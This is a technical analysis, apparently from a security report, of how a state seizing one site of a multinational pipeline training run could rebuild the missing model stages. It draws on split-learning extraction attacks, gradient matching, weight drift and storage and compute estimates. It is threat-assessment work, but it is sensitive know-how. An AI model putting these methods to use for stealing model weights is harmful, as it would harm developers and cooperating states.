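A state at site A or B has a record of only one end of each missing stage. The closest tested precedent is split learning, where a client holds the first layers of a network and a server holds the rest. Researchers developed it to let hospitals, for example, train a shared model without handing over patients' records. The client runs its data through its layers and sends the activations to the server, which finishes the forward pass and returns the activation gradient. Pipeline stages also exchange activations and gradients across their boundaries.

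A server trying to obtain the client's layers has the same problem as a state that lacks an earlier stage, and a client trying to obtain the server's layers is in the position of a state at site A. The attacks on layers described here all used small image classifiers, whose labels only name the object in the picture. A server with the labels therefore still lacks the input, which makes it more like site B than site C, whose labels contain the text.

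### Earlier stages: guessing the inputs and the weights together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, assumed that the server knows the architecture of the client's layers but has neither their weights nor any images. The server builds a clone r with random weights φ. It then looks for weights and an input x̃ that together reproduce the recorded activation h₁, by making this error as small as possible:

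‖r(x̃; φ) − h₁‖²

The search alternates between the two unknowns:

1. The server keeps the clone's weights fixed and adjusts the guessed image to bring the clone's output closer to h₁.
2. It keeps the guessed image fixed and adjusts the weights for the same purpose.
3. It repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

Adjusting both at once often gave poor results. The server also penalises guessed images that have abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, because real photographs are mostly smooth.

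Errors in the guessed inputs and the guessed weights can cancel out. Suppose the missing stage multiplies its input by a single weight, and the recorded output is 6. An input of 3 and a weight of 2 would fit, but so would an input of 2 and a weight of 3. We couldn't tell which pair is right from more recordings, because doubling the weight and halving every guessed input leaves all the outputs unchanged.

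The table shows how often the clone, joined to the server's own layers, classified new images correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. Each has ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Client's layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 86% | 58% |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 54% |
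| 3 | 94% | 81% | 55% |
| 4 | 76% | 66% | 44% |
| 5 | 65% | 12% | 47% |
| 6 | 63% | 16% | 19% |
| Original model | 98% | 88% | 71% |

The clone was nearly as good as the original when it replaced one layer of a digit classifier, but it was close to useless when it replaced six layers of the CIFAR-10 model. A pipeline stage may have 20 layers or more, each far larger than these.

Text might make the search easier in one respect, because the guessed input would have to be a sequence of tokens from a known vocabulary, which is a much tighter restriction than smoothness. If the state could first recover the text, as the attacks on activations try to do, only the weights would remain unknown and the task would become ordinary layer-wise distillation.

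### Earlier stages: the held layers as a fixed teacher

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses a better source of information, the layers that the server already holds. Those layers classify images correctly only if they receive activations like those the client's layers produce, so a substitute client that gets correct answers from them must produce similar activations. The server needs labelled examples of its own, about 0.1 to 5% as many as the client has, but it doesn't need recorded activations or knowledge of the client's architecture.

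In the simpler version of the attack, the server freezes its own layers after training ends and puts a substitute with random weights in front of them. It runs its examples through the substitute and then the frozen layers, compares the predictions with the labels, and passes the error back through the frozen layers to update the substitute.

In the stronger version, the server trains the substitute while the original run is still in progress. At every step it uses its own current layers to train the substitute, but those layers change only through the genuine training, so the client notices nothing.

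The next table compares these versions with a model that the server trained only on its own examples. The client held the first two blocks of layers. Tiny ImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and server's examples | Own examples only | Final server layers as teacher | Changing server layers as teacher | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 per class | 63% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
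| CIFAR-10, 250 per class | 74% | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 per class | 14% | 70% | 73% | 80% |

The server's layers helped far more than its examples, especially on the hardest task. Training the substitute with the series of intermediate layers also worked better than using the final ones, raising accuracy from 83% to 91% with a single image of each digit. Gao and Zhang think the gradually changing layers guide the substitute towards the original's activations more precisely than one final target can. Skipping the first 100 batches raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%, presumably because the server's layers were still close to random that early in training.

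A state could follow this method by training a substitute alongside the run from the day of the seizure. It could also save copies of its stage and train the substitute later. A third of Llama 3 405B takes up about 270 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the state could easily keep hundreds of copies.

Depth mattered here too, but less than in the search for inputs and weights. These are the gaps in accuracy between the substitute and the original client, in percentage points:

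| Data set | One block missing | Two blocks missing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.10 | 4.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.33 | 3.49 |

The server had more examples in the two-block tests, so the effect of depth alone is probably larger than the table shows. In a separate test on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79% with one missing block to 69% with four.

A block in these tests can contain a convolution (a layer that scans the image with small filters), an activation function and a pooling step. Gao and Zhang give UnSplit's accuracy on MNIST as 93.75% for one block and 63.3% for two, the same figures that Erdoğan and colleagues report for three and six layers. Probably only two of the six "layers" in the earlier table have weights in the MNIST model, which makes the drop in accuracy with depth even more discouraging.

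### A site in the middle

Gao and Zhang also tested a setup where the client keeps both the first and the last layers, which puts the server in the position of site B. The server trains a substitute for each end, with its own layers fixed between them. On MNIST, the server held only one of the five layers, but with five images per digit the rebuilt model reached 92% accuracy, against 63% for a model trained on those images alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 36% with 10 images per class and 93% with 250.

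The layers the server held also made up for gaps in its examples. The server held all but the first two blocks and had no images of the digit 3, but the substitute and the server's layers together recognised 95% of the 3s. A state might benefit in the same way if its public text lacked a subject that the secret training data covered.

A state training a substitute has less reason to worry about matching the original architecture than about making the substitute large enough. On MNIST, a substitute with the same structure as the client's layers reached 97.2% and a more complex one reached 97.1%, but a simpler one reached only 73.6%.

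These results are encouraging for the optimistic view, but they mainly show that held layers reduce the number of distinct examples needed. A state already has plenty of public text but is short of compute. In one of Gao and Zhang's configurations, the server ran 50 images through the substitute 2,000 times each, for a total of 100,000 runs, almost as many as two passes over the client's 54,000 images. A language model normally sees most of its text only once or a few times, so it isn't clear how much a fixed teacher would reduce the total amount of training.

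The method also does not use most of the information the state has. It trains the substitute on one label per example, without using recorded activations. A state at site B could also require the substitute's outputs to resemble the recorded h₁ in their averages and correlations, even without knowing which text produced which vector. Gao and Zhang did not try this.

### Later stages: learning from returned gradients

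A state at site A has the opposite problem, because it has inputs and returned gradients but no outputs. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) studies almost the same situation. In split federated learning, several clients hold copies of the early layers, which they average from time to time, while one server holds the later layers. The server returns gradients but no predictions. The attacker is a client that knows the early layers' weights and the later layers' architecture.

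They tried five ways of training a replacement for the server's layers:

- **Crafted images.** The attacker starts with random noise and a label, and uses the returned gradients to change the noise until the server's loss is low. It then trains the replacement on many such images.
- **Generated images.** The attacker trains a generator network to produce low-loss images for each label.
- **Gradient matching.** The attacker trains the replacement to return the same gradients as the server, using images from a related data set.
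- **Training data.** The attacker has some of the real training images and trains the replacement on them in the ordinary way, with no use of gradients.
- **Training data with soft labels.** The attacker also requests gradients for wrong labels. If the gradient for "cat" resembles the gradient for the correct label, "dog", the replacement learns to give "cat" some probability.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 11-layer model that scored 91.9%. "Fixed" means the server's weights hardly changed during the attack, as in fine-tuning, and "changing" means the server was training from scratch. The last row is for a model the attacker trained on the same real images without using the early layers it held.

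| Method | Fixed, 2 missing | Fixed, 5 missing | Fixed, 8 missing | Changing, 2 missing | Changing, 5 missing | Changing, 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted images | 92% | 83% | 35% | 86% | 36% | 15% |
| Generated images | 92% | 85% | 19% | 86% | 40% | 17% |
| Gradient matching | 92% | 80% | 12% | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| Training data | 92% | 91% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| Training data with soft labels | 92% | 90% | 71% | 90% | 87% | 57% |
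| Held layers unused | 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Gradient matching produced a replacement that agreed with the original on 99.9% of test images when two layers were missing and the weights were fixed. It did little better than guessing with eight missing layers, and it failed even with two when the weights were changing. Li and colleagues found that the gradient for the same image differed drastically from one pass through the data to another, so the attacker was trying to match many different models at once. They reduced the problem by waiting until epoch 160 of 200, when the weights were changing more slowly.

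The host state at site A faces both difficulties, because it lacks two-thirds of the layers and the model is training from scratch. It also gets less from each input than this attacker, who could submit one image with each of the ten possible labels and collect ten gradients. The host state can record only the gradient for the word that actually came next.

Simply using the training data held up best. This method used no gradients, so its success shows the value of the early layers. When eight layers were missing, having the other three added 21 points for an attacker with 1,000 images and 6 points for one with 5,000, although the two comparisons used different settings (fixed and changing weights). *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It recovered early layers from simulated measurements of a processor's power use, kept them, and trained the remaining layers from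 random weights. In three image networks, recovering more of the early layers substantially reduced the number of labelled images needed to match the original's accuracy.

Results were worse on harder tasks. With five missing layers and 1,000 training images, Li and colleagues came close to the original's accuracy on three easy image sets but fell more than 20 percentage points short on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they were about 10 points short with only two missing layers.

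### Matching outputs and gradients together

Gradients can also supplement outputs instead of replacing them. Suppose a state has all four messages that cross the boundaries of a missing stage k. These are the input hₖ₋₁, the output hₖ, the gradient gₖ that the next stage sends in, and the gradient gₖ₋₁ that the missing stage sends back. It can train a replacement r to reproduce both of the messages that the missing stage sent:

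ℓ = ‖r(hₖ₋₁; φ) − hₖ‖² + λ‖Jᵣᵀgₖ − gₖ₋₁‖²

Jᵣ is the replacement's Jacobian, and λ is the weight on the gradient error. Training doesn't require computing Jᵣ explicitly, because an ordinary backward pass through the replacement, starting from gₖ, produces Jᵣᵀgₖ.

For example, a stage that turns one number into another might have a recorded input of 1 and output of 2, with a gradient of 3 entering from the next stage and a gradient of 6 going back. The formulas 2x and x + 1 both turn 1 into 2. But the slope at that input must be 6/3 = 2, which rules out x + 1, since it would have sent back 3.

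At the width of Llama 3 405B, each token's output supplies 16,384 equations, and its gradient supplies another 16,384. If a missing stage has 135 billion weights, outputs alone provide as many equations as unknowns after about 1,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and outputs with gradients do so after about 500. The equations are nonlinear and many of them overlap, so 500 sequences may not be enough to find the weights. But the count suggests that gradients only about double the evidence per token when the outputs are already available.

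Almost no single site would have all four messages, though two states that pooled their logs might. The last site in an ordinary pipeline has matched pairs and is best placed to rebuild the rest, but the gradients add nothing for it. The layers it lacks begin with the text and send no gradient back beyond it, so a replacement would have no outgoing gradient to match.

### What training on slopes achieved

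Researchers call this approach Sobolev training, after Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions depends on their slopes as well as their values. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, tested it on several small problems. To avoid computing whole Jacobians, they matched the products of the Jacobians with random vectors. Pipeline traffic contains a product of the same form, with gₖ in place of the random vector. Unlike random vectors, which eventually cover every direction, gₖ covers only directions that affected the loss. That may be acceptable to a state, which cares most about those directions.

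Known slopes can reduce the number of examples needed. Four points determine a cubic curve, for instance, but two are enough if the slope at each is known. The potential saving is much greater for a function with many inputs and a single output, because each example comes with one value and a slope for every input. A pipeline stage has as many outputs as inputs, and the record contains just one product per sequence, so the saving is closer to the cubic's.

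Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks to imitate seven standard mathematical functions. Training on slopes as well as values reduced the error on new inputs for six of the functions, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was a very bumpy function, where slopes at a few points were misleading. They also trained small networks to imitate larger ones that played three Atari games. Using slopes made the imitations more accurate, mostly when there were few recorded game states to learn from.

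Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed what matching slopes means in practice. If T is the original, S is the imitation and ξ is random noise of small size σ, then on average

‖T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ)‖² ≈ ‖T(x) − S(x)‖² + σ²‖J_T − J_S‖²

Matching a stage's outputs and Jacobians is nearly the same as matching its outputs on slightly perturbed inputs. This could limit the errors that build up when a state connects several replacement stages. But recorded gradients constrain only part of the Jacobian, so they would give only part of this protection.

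Their experimental results are less favourable for large data sets. They trained a four-layer network to imitate a nine-layer one on CIFAR-100, using either the larger network's outputs alone or its outputs and an approximation of its Jacobian.

| Images per class | Outputs only | Outputs and Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 50 | 45.7% | 47.8% |
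| 100 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 56.6% | 51.3% |

The Jacobian helped by up to five points when images were scarce and hurt by as much when they were plentiful. A state that recorded months of training would have plenty of examples if it could combine records from different steps. Part of the harm may have occurred because the imitation was too small to match both targets at once. A full-size replacement stage would not have that limitation.

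Srinivas and Fleuret also found Jacobians harder to match at greater depth. In a separate test on a 34-layer network, training reduced the Jacobian error by 26% at the shallowest point but only 1% at the deepest. They suspect that the signal used to correct the Jacobians fades as it travels back through many layers. A transformer might suffer less, because it has connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which their nine-layer imitation lacked.

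According to *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020), a wide enough two-layer network can fit any set of values and slopes, provided the inputs are not too close together. In theory, then, a replacement could match everything in the log and still behave differently on new text, so the state would have to keep some records out of training to test it.

### When the outputs are unseen but the labels are known

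A state at site A can't use the error in the outputs, because it has none. It has to build a replacement R for everything from the boundary to the final predictions, and compare R's predictions with the true next words y:

ℓ = L(R(h₁; φ), y) + λ‖∂L(R(h₁; φ), y)/∂h₁ − g₁‖²

L is the usual next-word loss. The term after it compares the gradient the replacement would send back to A with the one A actually received.

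Judging only by the amount of data, gradients matter much more here than they did with known outputs, because each position supplies one correct word but 16,384 gradient numbers. Those numbers also contain traces of the model's predictions. If the correct word is "leaves" and C gave it a probability of 30% and "sails" 10%, the gradient at C's final step is −0.7 for "leaves" and +0.1 for "sails". Such detail makes distillation more efficient than learning from text alone. But the gradient passes back through all the missing layers before it reaches A, so A's operators can't read the probabilities directly. And if the model was almost certain of the correct word, its prediction of that word adds almost nothing to the gradient.

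When Li and colleagues added the gradient error to the ordinary loss in this way, the ordinary loss usually dominated and the gradient term even made results worse, so they used gradients to make soft labels instead. Their result is the most direct evidence on the objective that a state at A would use, though it comes from a preliminary test on a small image model.

Czarnecki and colleagues had more success with a related objective. They trained a small module to predict gradients from the activation and the label, so that the early part of a network could train without waiting for the later part to return them. The module predicted the class, computed its own loss and differentiated it to get the gradient. They adjusted the module until both its loss and its gradient agreed with the real ones, which required the true loss but not the later part's predictions.

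On CIFAR-10, a network split into four parts reached 88.5% accuracy with modules trained only on the true gradients, 93.2% with modules trained only on the true loss, and 93.5% with modules trained on both. On ImageNet, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses 86.9% of the time with the loss alone and 87.4% with both, compared with 92.3% for a network trained normally. Adding gradients to the loss therefore helped little. These scores measure how well the early layers trained on predicted gradients, which can differ from how closely the modules copied the later layers.

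A state at A might get only the average loss for each step, not the individual losses. It could still require the replacement to match that average, but one number per step provides much less information than the gradients.

For a state at site B, the same objective would apply to C's stage alone, with h₂ and g₂ in place of h₁ and g₁. The state would have half as many layers to replace as a state at A, but it would first need the labels. Erdoğan and colleagues inferred hidden labels by trying each possible label and choosing the one whose gradients best matched the real gradients. They got every label right when a single layer was missing. With two missing layers, Gao and Zhang found that the same method did no better than guessing, while their own substitutes identified 97% of labels on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. A language model has far more possible labels than the ten in MNIST or CIFAR-10,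 so a state at B would probably do better to recover the text from activations.

### Tests on language models

Recent work on split language models has mostly tried to recover text rather than the missing layers. The attacks described in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) try to recover the client's private data. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) directly measured how much gradients help, but again for recovering text, and they gave the attacker a copy of the client's layers. With GPT-2 split in the middle, gradients raised the share of tokens recovered from 94.2% to 97.4%, and the share of 32-token passages recovered without error from 13.7% to 37.8%.

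Work on copying language models usually assumes that the attacker can see the model's outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the final layer of commercial models by querying them. This would help a state at A only if it could also query the model, and the state would still lack all the transformer layers in between. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), recovering every weight of a model with billions of weights remains impractical. However, the state only needs layers that do the same job as the originals.

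One test did combine held and missing parts in a large language model. *Taylor Unswift* (2024), which proposes a way to release a model while hiding some of its weights, replaced the feed-forward weights of Llama 3 8B with random ones, then trained those parts to reproduce the original model's output probabilities on web text. The retrained model had a perplexity of about 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. The attackers in this test had more to work with than a state at A would, since they could see the original's outputs and kept its attention weights.

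That result counts against the optimistic view, but the researchers wanted to show that their protection worked and had little reason to train the copy for long. Matching only the final outputs also provides much less training signal than layer-wise distillation, which did work starting from random weights in the image generator.

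## How much usable traffic and compute a replacement needs

Layer-wise distillation normally copies a finished model, so every matched pair describes the same function. A host state records a model in training, whose missing stages change after every step. If θₖ(t) stands for the weights of missing stage k at step t, a pair recorded at that step satisfies

hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θₖ(t))

The state wants the stage as it was at the last recorded step, because that version fits the weights it holds. A pair recorded at an earlier step comes from an older version of the stage, so it helps only if the stage has changed little since then. This drift limits how much of a long log the state can use.

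### What drift does to a replacement

Suppose a stage multiplies its input by a single weight, and the weight is 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 at three recorded steps. A replacement fitted equally to all three records learns the average, 2.2, although the current stage uses 2.4. Ten times as many records from the same steps would not reduce the error. But if the weight fluctuates around 2.4, with values such as 2.3, 2.5 and 2.4, the average is right and the old records do no harm. Drift therefore harms the replacement most when the weights keep moving in one direction.

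The state could train only on its newest records, or give them more weight. It could also train on the records in the order they were made, so that the replacement follows the original as it changes, much as Gao and Zhang's substitute followed the server's intermediate layers.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, largely determines how fast the stage moves. With Adam and similar optimisers, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. For its 405-billion-parameter model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a peak rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and a cosine schedule that lowers it to 8 × 10⁻⁷ over 1.2 million steps:

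η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here T is the length of the schedule. The learning rate η is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ halfway through. Over the last 5% of the schedule it averages about 1 × 10⁻⁶, roughly forty times lower. If successive updates pointed in random directions, D steps would move a weight by about η√D. Over 60,000 steps, a weight would move about 0.01 in the middle of the run but only 0.0002 at the end. Records from the end of such a run should therefore be far more consistent with each other than records from the middle.

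Newer models often keep the learning rate high for longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell to a tenth of its peak near the end. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) kept the rate constant until the end of pretraining for all but the smallest of its open models. It then averaged the last few saved copies of the weights and lowered the rate during a further stage called mid-training. The state would know the schedule in either case, because its own site needs the schedule to update the weights it holds.

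Averaging may even make some drift useful to the state. *WSM* (2025) finds that weights range widely under a constant learning rate and converge on one region as the rate falls. Developers can also reach that region by averaging checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), and models there perform better than any single constant-rate checkpoint. A replacement fitted to records from many late steps learns roughly the average of the functions the stage computed during those steps. If those functions differ only slightly, their average is close to the function that the averaged weights would compute, so the replacement might perform better than the stage did at any one step. Nobody appears to have tested this.

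### How fast open models change

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measures weight changes in the three feed-forward matrices of one layer of OpenCoder, a code model trained at a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Over 1,000 steps, the matrices moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as a random walk would have. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late. Later updates partly cancelled earlier ones, so the weights moved within a shrinking region even though the learning rate never fell.

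Converted into distances, the changes in the weights were about 0.005 to 0.006 over 1,000 steps and about 0.013 over 20,000 late steps, so an interval twenty times as long brought only two or three times as much change. This helps a state with a long log, because records from 20,000 steps ago may not be much worse than those from 1,000 steps ago. The matrices also grew by more than 80% over pretraining, so a change of a given size mattered less by the end.

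The model's behaviour became stable even though the neurons responsible for it kept changing. A replacement stage does not need the same neurons as the original, so such changes inside a missing stage would not matter as long as the activations at its boundaries stayed the same.

The weights of large models may settle later in training than those of small ones. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the scale of the weights in Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints. In the 70-million-parameter model, the scale of one kind of attention weight peaked early and then fell by 46%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, that scale was still rising when training ended.

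*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds that after 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, Pythia's activations grouped similar inputs much as the final model's did. But broader features, such as the share of variation along a single direction, took until about 25% of training to stabilise. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that the geometry of activations passed through the same three phases at every depth during pretraining.

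The early similarity is of limited use to a state because the measures ignore rotations. A high score therefore doesn't show that a replacement trained on one set of activations would fit the next stage. After those 5,000 steps, Pythia's activations were also very similar to those of Mamba, a model with a different architecture, but a Mamba layer couldn't be expected to work in Pythia because the two models use different coordinates.

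*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) instead checks whether the same small dictionary of activations describes a layer at two points in training. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the first two layers matched their final form during the last third of training. No other layer settled, and deeper layers had changed more by the second-to-last checkpoint. This is encouraging for a state at the last site, because it lacks the early layers, but a state at the first site would need the layers that keep changing.

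Engineers sometimes combine weights from different training steps, which suggests that small amounts of drift are tolerable. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves each layer only when it has changed enough since its last save, so a model restored after a crash has layers from different steps. It limits how old any layer can be. DeepSeek uses a similar mixture when training becomes unstable. The model processes the text with its current weights but uses weights from an earlier step to choose expert blocks, and DeepSeek reports no loss of performance.

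A state would most want to know how much the loss rises when a stage from one step is joined to neighbours from a later step, but none of these measurements shows this. Anyone could measure it without training by swapping a third of the layers between checkpoints of an open model. The K2 Team has published 68 checkpoints of its largest model, so the experiment is possible even at a few hundred billion parameters. A host state could also make a rough estimate by running saved versions of its own stage on the same activations and comparing their outputs.

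### When the other sites disconnect

If the other countries can see the seizure, they will probably disconnect their sites, which will end the recording. The state can still run its own stage on any input, but only the other sites can compute what the missing stages would do.

Researchers who distil a finished model can generate more training examples from it. If the copy does badly on legal documents, they can run legal documents through the original. They can also feed the original the copy's slightly wrong activations and record the output. The state cannot do either, because it has only a log of the text the model processed during the recording period, with each passage captured at one particular training step. It cannot run an old passage through the final version of a missing stage to update the recorded input-output pair.

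The amount of usable traffic depends more on when recording began than on when the seizure happened. A state that had secretly copied messages for months before the seizure would have a long log, while one that started recording that day would have only what crossed the link before the other sites reacted.

Even a short delay in cutting the connection would let the state record a large amount of training data. Meta reports about 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 processors when training its 405-billion-parameter model, which works out to about 2.7 million tokens per second, or almost 10 billion an hour. If the other sites took a day to cut the connection, the state would record data for about 230 billion tokens. A pipeline between countries would probably run more slowly, so the state would record fewer.

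### The traffic from one run of Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so at two bytes per number, each token's activation takes up about 33 kilobytes, as does its gradient. A boundary carries 33 terabytes in each direction per billion tokens, or about 510 petabytes in each direction over the whole run of 15.6 trillion tokens. Recording both directions would take just over an exabyte (a billion gigabytes).

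Meta's storage system for this run held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers. One direction of traffic at one boundary would fill it in about 32 days, less than half the roughly 67 days the run would take without interruptions. Writing speed is much less of a constraint, since the traffic is 88 gigabytes per second in each direction and Meta's system could sustain 2,000 gigabytes per second.

A state does not need the whole run. One trillion tokens of activations take up 33 petabytes, about a seventh of Meta's storage, and pass between sites in a little over four days. One hundred billion take up 3.3 petabytes and pass in about ten hours. A state at the last site needs only the activations and the labels, and the labels add a few bytes per token.

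The next table compares Meta's model with two newer ones. K2-Horizon 375B, from November 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 61 layers and 23.6 billion active weights per token, and it was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

| Model | Numbers per token | Per token | Per billion tokens | Whole run, one direction |
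|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 33 kB | 33 TB | 510 PB |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 6,144 | 12 kB | 12 TB | 186 PB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28,672 | 57 kB | 57 TB | 1,890 PB |

K2-Horizon has almost as many weights as Meta's model but produces less than half the traffic because its layers are narrower. DeepSeek's model is only 7,168 wide, but it passes four parallel streams of that width between layers. DeepSeek notes that this increases the traffic between pipeline stages. For the table, we assume that all four streams cross the boundary.

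An even larger open-weight model, *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion weights and a width of 7,168. According to NVIDIA, its developer has not disclosed how much text the model was trained on, so the traffic for its whole training run can't be calculated.

Batch size affects how much drift a log of a given length contains. Meta used batches of about 16 million tokens for most of the run, so a trillion tokens covers about 60,000 weight updates. DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million, so the same number of tokens covers fewer than 11,000. But larger batches often come with larger updates, and DeepSeek's peak learning rate was 2.5 times Meta's.

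### The compute for a replacement

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Meta's model, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's figure.

A quarter of the layers has about 101 billion weights. If the state has matched pairs, it can train a replacement for them without running the rest of the model, so 100 billion tokens would take

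6 × 101 billion × 100 billion ≈ 6.1 × 10²² operations

or 0.16% of the original compute. In general, if the replacement covers a share s of the model and trains on D tokens, and the original trained on D₀ tokens, the cost as a fraction of the original is

s × D / D₀

The table applies this formula to different token counts. If training uses the same records several times, every pass counts towards D.

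| Layers replaced | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | As many tokens as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Llama 3.1 405B | 0.16% | 1.6% | 25% |
| Two-thirds of Llama 3.1 405B | 0.43% | 4.3% | 67% |
| A quarter of K2-Horizon 375B | 0.17% | 1.7% | 25% |

The main uncertainty is how many tokens a replacement needs. The calculation simply converts an assumed token count into a percentage, and the results differ by a factor of more than 150. The lowest would support the optimistic view, and the highest would largely support the view that rebuilding takes much of the compute needed to train a new model.

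In the three-site example, the state lacks two-thirds of the layers. If it holds a third of Meta's processors and runs them at the same speed, it would need about 21 hours to train the replacements on 100 billion tokens, nine days for a trillion, and 134 days for 15.6 trillion. Training a new model from scratch on the same processors would take about 201 days.

These figures exclude failed attempts and joint training. Joint training would add only about 0.3% if it took as many tokens as Bercovich and colleagues used. The figures also assume matched pairs. A state at A or B has only one-ended records, so it would also have to run its own layers and might need many more tokens.

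K2-Horizon's percentages are almost the same as Meta's, but its pretraining took about 18 times fewer operations (about 2.1 × 10²⁴ by the same rule), because each token uses only a small part of the model. Its layers may still be hard to rebuild. A quarter of the model has about 94 billion weights, and each token uses only 8 of the 192 main experts in a layer. If the replacement had the same design and used its experts evenly, a log of a trillion tokens would train each expert on only about 42 billion. The traffic also doesn't show which experts the original used. A mixture-of-experts stage might therefore need a longer log than an ordinary one.

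A state with limited storage could instead train the replacement during the run and discard each message after use. To keep up with every token, a replacement for a quarter of the layers would need about 4,100 processors, a quarter of Meta's cluster. If the state used only one token in sixteen, 256 processors would be enough, and they would process almost a trillion tokens over the run. The smaller cluster would be easier to hide, but the messages for most of those tokens would come from versions of the model that were far from finished.

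### What scaling laws imply about the number of tokens

The best general evidence on how much data a copy needs comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and used some as teachers for others. Each student learned to match its teacher's next-word probabilities instead of the words in the text. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss:

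L_S = L_T + m (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The factor m depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have done if trained on the same amount of plain text. The formula fitted the results to within about 1%.

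The term containing D, the number of tokens, shrinks as a power of D, so each further improvement takes more tokens than the last. If the remaining gap to the teacher fell as D^−0.3, for example, halving it would take about ten times as many tokens. A state that wanted a rough copy could then stop early, while one that wanted the last few points of performance might need most of a new training run. Pluralis's attack test showed a similar pattern.

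Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training when the student has few tokens or little compute, but ordinary training always catches up eventually, and it takes longer to do so for larger students. A 101-billion-parameter replacement trained on a trillion tokens would get only ten tokens per parameter. If the same pattern holds for stages, distillation should help at that ratio.

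Busbridge and colleagues also find that a developer who must train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to spend all the compute on training the student directly. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. This favours the state, because the other sites have already helped to train the teacher and run it on every token, and the outputs are in the log.

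A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is 20 tokens per weight, which Busbridge and colleagues followed for many of their models. At that rate, replacing a quarter of Meta's model would take about 2 trillion tokens and 3.2% of the original compute. Meta used almost 39 tokens per weight, which would raise those figures to 3.9 trillion tokens and 6.2%. These are reasonable guesses if a state training on activations needs as many tokens as developers training on text. But the rule concerns whole models trained on plain text, and nobody has shown that it applies to a single stage.

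The real requirement could be much lower, because the state would learn from recorded activations, while Busbridge and colleagues' student models had only next-word probabilities. The earlier count of equations and unknowns gave a minimum of about 8 million tokens. Meta's training set was almost two million times larger, so the theoretical minimum does little to narrow the range.

It could also be higher than the scaling law suggests, because Busbridge and colleagues used fixed, fully trained teachers. Drift would add an error that more tokens from the same period could not remove. A quarter of Llama 3.1 405B is also about eight times as large as the largest model in their experiments. To measure the effect of drift, researchers could fit one replacement stage to records from a fixed open model and another to records from a series of its checkpoints.

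### An early seizure and a late one

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. If a state seizes a site early in the run, the recorded teacher is a poor one. Students in the experiments sometimes outperformed weak teachers, but even a perfect rebuild would give the state a half-trained model, and it would have to finish the training by itself.

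The next table estimates the total compute and time needed by a state that lacks two-thirds of Llama 3.1 405B. It assumes that a trillion recorded tokens are enough at every stage of the run, that the rebuilt model is as good as the original was at that point, and that the state has suitable text for the rest of training. The times in days are for a site with a third of Meta's processors.

| Time of seizure | Rebuilding | Finishing the training | Total | Days |
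|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 4.3% | 90% | 94% | 190 |
| Halfway | 4.3% | 50% | 54% | 109 |
| 95% of the way through | 4.3% | 5% | 9% | 19 |
| At the end | 4.3% | 0% | 4% | 9 |
| New model from scratch | None | 100% | 100% | 201 |

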